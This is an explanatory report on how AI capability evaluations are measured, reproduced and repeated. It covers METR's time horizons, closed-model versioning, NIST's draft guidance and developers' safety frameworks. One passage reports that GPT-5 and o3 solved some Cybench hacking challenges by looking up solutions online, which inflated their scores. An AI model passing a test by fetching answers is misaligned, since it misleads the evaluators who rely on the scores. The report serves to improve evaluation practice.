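That is about 110 days, which seems faster than the 131 days METR calculated for models since 2023 and slower than the 89 days for models since 2024. Doubling times depend heavily on the starting date, so the new figure is evidence of a change of pace only if it covers the same period as the figure it is compared with.

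It does allow a check on Cotra's forecasts. In January, she expected the best horizon on METR's software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after seeing Opus 4.6's February result, she called this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, well above her January forecast but less than half of her March one. However, the new suite isn't identical to the one she had in mind.

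Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. Models fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments, and they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The summary adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the staff's verdict may be too harsh for the newest models.

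A likely reason for the gap is that developers find it harder to train models for work that software can't check, such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such company data to argue that the time-horizon trend greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. It compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work with time horizons that others have extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

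Naam's comparison is a good reason not to apply the trend to everyday research work, but METR didn't measure the long horizons in that comparison. METR had also already found that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. They were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

### Does ten times longer always mean equally harder?

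Under METR's formula, every doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks from the January revision. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models, much as item response theory does when it links two versions of a test. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

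Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Both versions of GPT-4 had horizons of between three and nine minutes, a range where difficulty barely changes with task length, so a small difference in measured ability can change the horizon by several minutes. The 57% drop for GPT-4 1106 in the January revision may therefore reflect only a slight change in its results, even though it contributed to the shorter doubling time.

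Nguyen and Fithian checked their approach by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. It predicted better than the standard approach on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The different curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so the correction matters more for the earlier part of the trend than for its latest points.

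Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability on its software tasks, even where the minutes and hours on its axis are misleading.

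Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. Their main concern is that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than those they studied. The relationship between task length and difficulty could flatten again or become much steeper. They raised this a month before METR's November update, which added much longer tasks. Until someone repeats their analysis on those tasks, it isn't clear that going from a day to a week is as big an improvement as going from an hour to seven hours.

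### What if the human times are wrong?

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on 29 November, carries the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

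The difference arises because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon. The ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

An error that affects only long tasks doesn't cancel out. Suppose one model has a horizon of 4 minutes and a later one has a horizon of 12 hours. The second horizon is 180 times as long, which is about 7.5 doublings. If the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the later model's horizon is 6 hours, which is only about 6.5 doublings. The true doubling time would then be about 15% longer than the published one.

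Such an error could go in either direction. The bias Barry described, in which time estimates for the longest tasks are mostly too high, would make progress look too fast. ErnestScribbler suggests the opposite could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and progress would look too slow. He couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

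METR's horizons also depend on how it calculates human times. It ignores failed attempts because people often fail for reasons that have little to do with a task's length. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa notes that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the human times by about 25%, and that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. He thinks METR's choices were reasonable and that consistency matters most.

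### Which conclusions survive?

The revisions and both reanalyses still show roughly exponential growth in time horizons on METR's kind of software tasks. Kwa had argued in January 2026 that the growth rate mattered more than any single model's horizon, because horizons spanning several orders of magnitude can reveal a trend even if each is imprecise.

Small differences between models are much less reliable. Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, even though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. He also says a company can't hand a model every task shorter than the model's 50% horizon, because some work needs a success rate of at least 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, and METR has fewer than that at all lengths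 combined.

The original paper's prediction that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030 now looks doubtful, though Kwa still defended it in January. It was based on a doubling time of about seven months. If the best horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026, 167 hours is just over two doublings away. That would take about seven months at the recent rate and 14 at the old one, so models would get there by early 2028 at the latest.

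Both dates depend on the trend continuing, and the data can't show whether it will. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, February 2026) showed that four reasonable statistical models fit METR's results equally well but make very different predictions.

Cotra doubts that the scale will still make sense for much longer tasks. Fixing a bug is usually a job for one person, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide up a month-long software project. METR already excludes the most obvious cases, since it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are more like the thousand problems than they appear. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any size, and a horizon of a year would mean little more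 than one of a few weeks. She expects dividing projects this way won't fully work, because even well-organised projects benefit when everyone understands the whole. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would require METR to collect a new kind of human baseline.

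## Can an evaluation be reproduced after the model has changed or been withdrawn?

When METR revised its time horizon estimates, it couldn't re-run some older models because they were no longer available. Anyone checking an older result may have the same problem, though how much it matters depends on the claim being checked.

"Reproducing" an evaluation can mean three things. A tester can repeat the run with the same setup to see how much the score varies by chance. Another team can run the same test on the same snapshot with its own computers and software, which may expose mistakes in the first team's setup. Or researchers can check whether the conclusion holds for other models, which they can do even after the original model is no longer available.

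The table applies this to Model A, the invented model that completed 310 of 500 bookkeeping tasks.

| Claim | What would confirm it | If the provider withdraws Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Model A scored 62% on this test | A repeat, and a re-run by another team | Nobody can re-run it, but others can re-score its saved answers |
| Model A did better than Model B | A test of both on the same items, under the same conditions | Saved results for each item still allow a paired comparison |
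| An AI system has completed this particular task | An inspection of the finished work | Nothing changes, if the tester kept the work |
| The product can do its customers' bookkeeping today | A new test of the current product | The old result isn't evidence about the replacement |
| AI models in general have trouble with tax codes | Tests of several other models | Researchers can still confirm or refute it |

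### What can researchers conclude from a closed model?

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that most research on closed models can't support general conclusions. They use "closed model" to mean a system that takes in text and returns text while the provider hides everything in between. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

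Their main argument is that a finding about a model is useful later only if the model's past answers predict the future answers of whatever has the same name. Providers can change a closed model without changing its name, and they rarely disclose the hardware, software or quantization they use. They also withdraw old models. For example, both versions of GPT-3.5 from the 2023 dispute over prime numbers are no longer available, so nobody can re-run the GPT-3.5 half of the comparison.

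Closed products also make it hard to tell which component produced a result, because the provider may have added a hidden system prompt, a content filter, web search or a calculator. Some tests also need the probabilities a model assigns to particular words. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. With access to the probabilities, researchers can check whether a model assigns a higher one to "leaves" than to "water". They can't check this from a single written answer, which may contain neither word.

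They accept closed models for existence proofs, which show that some system did a task at least once, and for producing solutions that people can check independently, such as mathematical proofs. For evaluating or comparing models, they consider closed models sufficient "only in principle". The provider would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give trustworthy assurances that it was doing both. They knew of no provider that met all these conditions. They advise researchers to use open-weight models wherever possible and think reviewers should be able to reject papers that don't deal with the problem.

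This standard is too strict for some capability evaluations. The best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, so a study limited to open models couldn't measure how capable the best AI is. Michaelov and colleagues reply that a closed model's high score can still serve as an upper reference point, though an unstable one, and that nobody should take claims about its superiority at face value. A dated snapshot used through an API is also better to study than a chat window, because the provider at least promises to keep the weights fixed. A result from a snapshot is good evidence about that snapshot for as long as the provider offers it unchanged.

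### How much warning do providers give?

In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about 100 papers. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept Codex available through a programme for them. In April 2025, it gave three months' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from its API. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model.

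All of these periods are shorter than the 137 days that journals in Gabashvili's sample typically took to publish a paper after receiving it. A provider could therefore announce and complete a model's retirement while a paper was under review.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring an old model back, but outsiders can't run it in the meantime. To reproduce an evaluation, a later team would also need the original serving software and settings, which a promise to preserve weights doesn't cover.

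### What do open weights solve?

Downloaded weights don't change on their own, but the developer can update or remove the public copy. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and, if the licence allows, to store a copy that others can use.

Open weights don't show what a model was trained on, so a later team may be able to reproduce a score exactly and still not know whether contamination inflated it. A few developers also publish training data and code, as with Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM.

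Many researchers can't afford the hardware to run a large model, so they pay a hosting company to run it. Most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in hosted open-weight models, so Michaelov and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that such services solve the versioning problem.

The same model can also perform differently on two hosts on the same day. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, warns in its July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, that the difference in capabilities can be material. One host may accept less text or use heavier quantization than the other. Software bugs and badly formatted prompts can also weaken a model, especially when evaluators run it themselves. The guidance recommends trying a few test items first and comparing the results with the developer's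 published score. If a re-run scores much lower than the original, the setup is therefore the first thing to check.

### Why does the same request get different answers?

Even at temperature zero, which should remove random choice, an unchanged model can answer the same request differently, because its calculations can vary slightly.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

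Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other users' traffic can therefore alter the last digits of a calculation. This changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost tied, but all the text after that point may then be different.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the team rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on how many requests were processed together, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

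Both birthplaces are correct, so a change in wording doesn't always change a score. A few scores did change, though, when Kübler and colleagues repeated a run. Users of closed models can't remove this variation because they don't control the servers.

### How close should a repeated score be?

Before deciding that a re-run has failed to reproduce a score, a tester needs to know how much the score normally varies. Suppose Model A always completes 250 of the 500 tasks, never completes 130, and completes each of the remaining 120 half the time. Its expected score is 62%. Only the 120 uncertain tasks make the score vary between runs, and the standard deviation is

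√(120 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 500 ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

Two single runs of the unchanged system would therefore differ by no more than about 3 points 95% of the time. If each team averaged five runs, the difference would usually be no more than about 1.4 points. A re-run score of 59.5% would be within the normal range for single runs, but if both scores were five-run averages, it would be a reason to suspect that something had changed.

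More runs help much less with claims about bookkeeping tasks outside the test. Five runs would reduce the standard error of the estimate for those claims only from 2.2 points to 1.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of these 500 tasks. NIST separates variation between runs from variation between tasks with generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that also estimates how hard each item is. It has tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks.

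An average score also doesn't show whether a system fails the same tasks each time. One system that scores 62% may fail the same 190 tasks on every run, so its owner can give those tasks to a person. Another with the same score may fail different tasks on each run, which makes its mistakes much harder to plan for. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which the researchers gave each agent every task five times. The outcome often changed between attempts under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. So a tester shouldn't assume that a newer model is at least as dependable because it matches or beats an old score.

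The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, while NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, which is a serious obstacle when a single task takes an agent hours. Testers who can't afford that could repeat a random sample of the tasks to get a rough idea of the variation between runs.

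### What does NIST ask evaluators to do?

NIST published its draft guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and cover automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, test or use AI systems.

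The draft has three parts:

1. Evaluators define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that suit that purpose.
2. They design the test procedure, document its settings, keep track of the results and look for bugs.
3. They analyse the results statistically, share details and data, and qualify their claims.

The third part matters most for reproduction. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft asks evaluators to consider publishing item-level results alongside the totals, and lists releasing transcripts as an "emerging" practice. The Princeton researchers would go further, because transcripts let outsiders check how an agent behaved as well as whether it succeeded. In a simulated customer service test, they found from their transcripts that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the accuracy scores didn't reveal.

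### The record a later reader needs

The International Network's guidance builds on NIST's draft and warns that saved logs may be impossible to interpret without the model version, provider, code version and settings. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, adds that evaluators should state the purpose of the test and any conflicts of interest. Together with the problems described above, these recommendations suggest the following minimum record:

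| Part of the record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| System | Snapshot name, provider or host, scaffold version, tools, and whether safeguards were on |
| Run | Date, prompts, temperature, reasoning effort, limits on time and tokens, hardware, and number of attempts |
| Test | Version, items used, exact version of the code, scoring rule, and date of the questions |
| Elicitation | Settings the testers tried and dropped, and their reasons |
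| Transcripts | All inputs, outputs and tool use, including failed attempts |
| Results | The outcome of every attempt at every item, with a margin of error for the total |
| Cost | Tokens, money and staff time |
| Purpose and interests | The question the test was meant to answer, and the testers' relationship with the developer |

The record of an evaluation should include its cost, because a larger budget can raise the score and a later team needs to know whether it can afford to repeat the test.

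If another language model graded the answers, that model is part of the test. ISED Canada asks evaluators to publish the grader's version and prompt. The provider may withdraw the grader before the tested model, and a new grader may be stricter. If the testers saved the transcripts, they can have the new grader mark both the old and new answers, so that both sets of scores follow the same standard.

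Transcripts can also show that a correct score doesn't mean what readers assume. NIST reviewed attempts at the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding a solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. A table of scores would have counted these as successes. These results would also be hard to reproduce, because the pages an agent can find will have changed by the time someone repeats the test. Even the same model snapshot may then score differently on the same questions.

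### Should item-level results be public?

The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish the content of each item, the test conditions, the model's responses and their scores. Every evaluation already produces these data, but most evaluators publish only the overall scores. The paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, to show that a common format is practical.

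With data like these, researchers can investigate a test without running any of the models again. One method compares the models' results on a question with their results on the rest of the test. Strong models should do better on the question than weak ones. In MMLU, the correlation was 0.84 for one question but close to zero or negative for a couple of others, which can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

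The team also found a problem in a test of simple deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the team grouped the items by which models had got them right, items with the same correct answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, which can't be seen from a total score.

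The most serious objection to publishing test items is that it makes contamination worse. The paper argues that developers can remove test items from their training data more easily if the items are public, and that outsiders can then check whether they did. But ISED Canada thinks public material is generally hard to keep out of training data, and that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially. The contamination of SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were public, supports ISED Canada's view.

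The paper allows for private test sets, access for approved researchers, and publication after a fixed delay, which suits benchmarks that replace their items regularly.

A second objection is the extra work. The paper notes that evaluators can publish answers they already have without running the models again, but they must convert, check and upload the data. It also acknowledges that combining and maintaining data from many groups takes sustained effort.

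Some details also need protection for reasons other than contamination. ISED Canada would withhold dangerous material, such as questions about making weapons, and methods for getting around a model's safeguards. It suggests giving the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer different levels of detail. The same approach could protect privacy and trade secrets. For example, bookkeeping tasks based on real accounts might identify customers, and a developer may not want competitors to train models on its model's answers.

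Evaluators could avoid most of these problems by publishing only the item number and outcome of each attempt. Another tester with access to the same items could then compare results item by item, which a published total doesn't allow. But outcomes alone don't show why a model failed or whether the answer key was wrong. To check either, someone outside the original team has to see the questions and answers, even if the public can't.

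## How often must an evaluation be repeated, and who requires it?

A full record lets a later team repeat an evaluation, but the team still has to decide when to do so. Testers can repeat it on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, or after certain events. These are usually a new snapshot, tool, or scaffold, wider access to the model, or an incident in which the system caused or nearly caused harm.

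Fixed test dates are easy for outsiders to check, and they catch changes that nobody noticed. But they aren't tied to when the system changes. If tests run every six months, a change made at a random time goes untested for three months on average, while an unchanged snapshot is retested anyway. Deadlines can also make the tests worse. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended, because its teams were still improving elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

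Retesting in response to events focuses effort on systems that have changed, but someone has to notice the event. A company knows when it adds a tool to its own product, but it may not know when its provider changes the model behind an alias. Methods for detecting such changes from outside don't show whether they matter. Gradual gains are also easy to miss, since a scaffold that improves slightly every week never produces an obvious event. It makes sense to let events prompt most tests and to schedule others by date in case a change goes unnoticed.

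Some events are reasons to revisit an evaluation even though the system stays the same. If a provider opens a model to the public after a trial with 100 vetted users, many more people will try to draw new capabilities out of it, so a result based on modest elicitation may no longer be enough. After an incident, testers should check whether the old test could have revealed the problem, because running it again won't help if it couldn't.

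### Which results does an update reopen?

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes a way to decide what to repeat. Reynolds calls an inference "projectible" if there is enough evidence to extend it from observed cases to a stated set of new cases. For example, Model A's score of 62% on 500 bookkeeping tasks may support a prediction about similar tasks but provide very little evidence about how the model would perform on one firm's accounts.

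Most practical claims need several such steps, which Reynolds calls links. Each link runs from a source to a target, and Reynolds describes both by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. Two links form a chain only if the target of one matches the source of the next in all five respects, or if separate evidence bridges the difference. Even then, the chain can fail if the links rest on incompatible assumptions.

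After an update, evaluators need to recheck only the links in their argument whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changed. They can often keep their task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the work. If the model has changed materially, they need new evidence for claims about its output.

Reynolds gives the example of an invented law firm that uses an AI system to draft memos, which lawyers then check. The firm will accept defects in up to 3% of the checked memos. For requests about termination clauses, one of 200 checked memos has a defect. The upper confidence bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the firm can use the system for these requests. For requests about notice periods, 18 of 200 have defects and the lower bound is 5.90%, so it can't. For a later version of the model, the result is "unresolved" because nobody has tested it. The firm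 can freeze the current version or commit to testing again after each update.

A link can also break when nobody has changed that part of the work. Suppose the lawyers caught 90% of the defects in the old model's drafts, and the same lawyers follow the same instructions after an update. Their catch rate would still fall if the new model invented fewer citations but more often left out an important case, which is harder to spot. Reynolds describes this problem for comparisons between systems, and it applies equally to two versions of one system.

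The approach takes less work than repeating everything, but evaluators must know what has changed. If a provider won't disclose this, Reynolds would not assume that old results still apply, and would approve the system only for a narrower use or under conditions. Nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions. The legal results are constructed, and Reynolds recommends comparing evaluators who use the method with others who don't.

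### One update, sorted

Suppose an accounting firm uses a bookkeeping product built on Model A, and a bookkeeper reviews every entry. The vendor replaces Model A with a newer snapshot and adds a tool that reads clients' bank transactions. The firm's clients, the review instructions and the rest of the scaffold stay the same.

| Evidence | What the update changed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the 500 tasks | The model | Re-run now |
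| Contamination check on those tasks | The training cutoff | Re-run now |
| Accuracy in reading bank transactions | The tool is new, so there is no old result | Run a first test now |
| Share of errors that bookkeepers catch | Possibly the kind of error | Spot-check |
| Transfer of entries to the firm's accounting software | Possibly the output format | Spot-check |
| Task definitions, answer key and scoring rule | Nothing | Carry over |
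| Human baseline on the 500 tasks | Nothing, but the people tested had no bank tool | Carry over, and state the difference |

For the spot-check on reviewers, the firm could give its bookkeepers 50 of the new model's entries with known errors. If they still catch 90% of errors, they will miss ten or more only about 2.5% of the time, so ten or more misses would be a good reason to repeat the full study. Fewer misses would be weaker evidence that the catch rate hasn't fallen. If it had dropped to 80%, the bookkeepers would still miss fewer than ten about 44% of the time, and the firm would wrongly keep the old figure.

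The firm needs a clear description of the update to use the table. If the vendor announced only "performance improvements", the firm would have to treat every result that might depend on the model as possibly out of date, and the table would save little retesting.

### How quickly does "the best AI" go out of date?

A claim about the best available AI can expire without any change to the system that someone tested. If capability doubles every d months, a result that is L months old is behind by a factor of

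2^(L/d)

The length of tasks that leading models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, leading models could complete tasks 1.2 times as long as an evaluation measured after one month, 3.2 times as long after six months and 10 times as long after a year. With METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the six-month figure would be only 1.9.

The factor of 3.2 applies to task length, so it can't be used to update a percentage score. Multiplying 62% by it would give 198%. The factor also describes a smooth trend, but the capability of the best model rises in jumps, so a result may stay current for two months and then go out of date within hours.

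The formula can also help set a schedule. If being behind by a factor of k is acceptable, a figure can be used for d × log₂(k) months, where d is the doubling time in months. For k = 1.5 and d = 3.6, that is 2.1 months. This period starts on the date when the tested model was the best available, so an evaluation that takes two weeks is already behind by a factor of about 1.1 when it is published.

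None of this applies to a claim about one fixed snapshot, because newer models don't change what that snapshot scored. Better elicitation may raise the same snapshot's score, but that gain comes from the tester's methods, so there is no reason to expect it to follow the doubling time of new models.

### Can testing keep up with releases?

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, gives typical times for testing dangerous capabilities. Developers can compare a new model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks within days. Tests of a particular skill whose absence experts think is holding attackers back take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early results are worrying. METR's evaluations take a similar amount of time.

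The most realistic tests simulate a large part of an attack, often with some volunteers using AI and others working without it. The Forum considers these tests too expensive to run for every model, and perhaps not informative enough to justify the expense. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models. In Reynolds' terms, this adds a link from the tested model to the others, which needs supporting evidence.

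Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks, an average of one every 12 days. If this pace continued for a year, the company would release 30 models, and a team that needed two weeks to evaluate each one would complete 26 evaluations. The team would end the year four models, or eight weeks of work, behind a single developer. If evaluations took place every six months, about 15 models would come out between tests.

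Several teams can work in parallel, and not every release needs a full evaluation. The Forum says that automated comparisons are often enough for incremental updates and for models well behind the leaders. This is reasonable if the new model scores below one that has already passed stricter tests, but riskier if it scores much higher than its predecessor. Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks before Neon, scored nine points above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index, so the predecessor's results would have been a poor substitute for testing Carbon itself.

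Quick comparisons also need benchmarks that can still distinguish between models. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless" (Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Armadin uses AI to test its customers' defences, so Slater has a commercial reason to stress how capable its agents are.

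The UK AI Security Institute sells no such product, and its results changed just as fast. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended range. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both of these OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised that range.

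The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result is so far weaker evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company. It is still good evidence of how fast models are improving, because less than eight months separated the first success on the easy range from complete success on the hardest. The doubling formula would not have predicted this, since the success rate went from zero to 100% between two models instead of following a smooth curve.

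### What do the rules require?

The main rules on repeat testing cover only the most capable models and the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described this part of the Code as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. When the Code came out, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported that enforcement would begin in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

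California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the companies set many of the details themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from September 2025.

| Rules | What counts as a material change | Fixed interval | What may carry over |
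|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | New capabilities, tools or uses; a serious incident; evidence that the old tests were inadequate | Updated report every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions | Parts of the assessment, if a model is at least as safe as a reference model |
| SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" model | Yearly review of the framework; summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No specific rule |
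| Anthropic | A model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed | Risk report every three to six months | One analysis for several similar models, with a justification |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model; a significant new feature or the release of weights; an unexpectedly large gain from an update | None for model tests | A finding of lower risk usually extends to distilled, fine-tuned or quantized versions |
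| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | None for model tests | The earlier assessment, if a later version has neither |

The EU Code ties evaluations to both specific events and a fixed schedule. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, summarises the process as lighter tests at trigger points during development, a full assessment before release, and monitoring afterwards. If a provider deliberately changes a released model enough to undermine its safety case, it must finish a new assessment before offering the changed version. The provider can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. A company that releases models very frequently might often skip the update for the latter reason, though each new model needs its own report.

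The Code is also the most specific about similar models. A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if the model scores no higher than a safe reference model on lightweight benchmarks and the provider knows of no material differences between the two. The provider then doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk. The benchmarks are again the weak point, because two models can both score 98% on a saturated test and still differ in a dangerous skill.

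SB 53 requires each developer's framework to explain when a model counts as substantially modified, which leaves the definition to the companies. OpenAI's trigger for incremental updates requires it to re-test when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain, but the company can learn of the gain only by running some test first. Quick automated comparisons can detect such gains, as long as OpenAI runs them on every update.

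Anthropic's trigger for an extra analysis could miss a series of small improvements. The company compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, including in the system cards it publishes at release. Each new card can therefore raise the level that the next model has to exceed to prompt an extra analysis. The regular risk report limits this problem because it covers all the models Anthropic offers publicly on a date at most 30 days before publication. For models it uses only internally, Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of deciding that one poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed.

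None of these rules requires anyone to repeat an ordinary capability test, so a vendor can keep advertising last year's bookkeeping score without breaking them.

### The numbers that companies dropped

Earlier frameworks had numeric triggers, most based on effective compute, which measures a model's improvement as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. A model with four times the effective compute of its predecessor performs as if its developer had trained the predecessor with four times the compute.

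In 2023, Anthropic promised new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for them after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

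These numbers were less exact than they looked. Anthropic counted elicitation gains in calendar months because it couldn't measure them directly, and it called measuring effective compute an open research question. Still, an outsider with the right data could have checked whether a model's effective compute had increased fourfold, whereas whether a model is "significantly more capable" is mostly up to the company that built it.

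### Are safety margins enough?

Developers can't test a model with every scaffold that someone might invent later, but they can leave a margin. If a model falls far short of a dangerous level in good tests, modest later gains shouldn't make it dangerous, and the developer can wait longer before testing again. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a margin for the possibility that customers would fine-tune a model, or thieves would steal and improve it, in the months after a test. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and California rules, that it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The company also records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

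The doubling formula can be used to roughly estimate the margin needed between tests of a developer's newest models. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 160-hour tasks, and the next test is six months away. If its models improve at the recent rate, the length of the tasks they can complete will grow by a factor of 3.2 by then, so today's best model should be limited to tasks shorter than 50 hours. For a single snapshot, the margin only has to cover gains from better elicitation.

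Nobody knows how much future tools will improve a model's results after it is tested. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with future ones. Better software around GPT-5.4 was enough to raise its Terminal-Bench 2 score by more than seven points. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't support confident predictions for the sixfold buffer in its first policy. A provider that discovers a problem late can restrict a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

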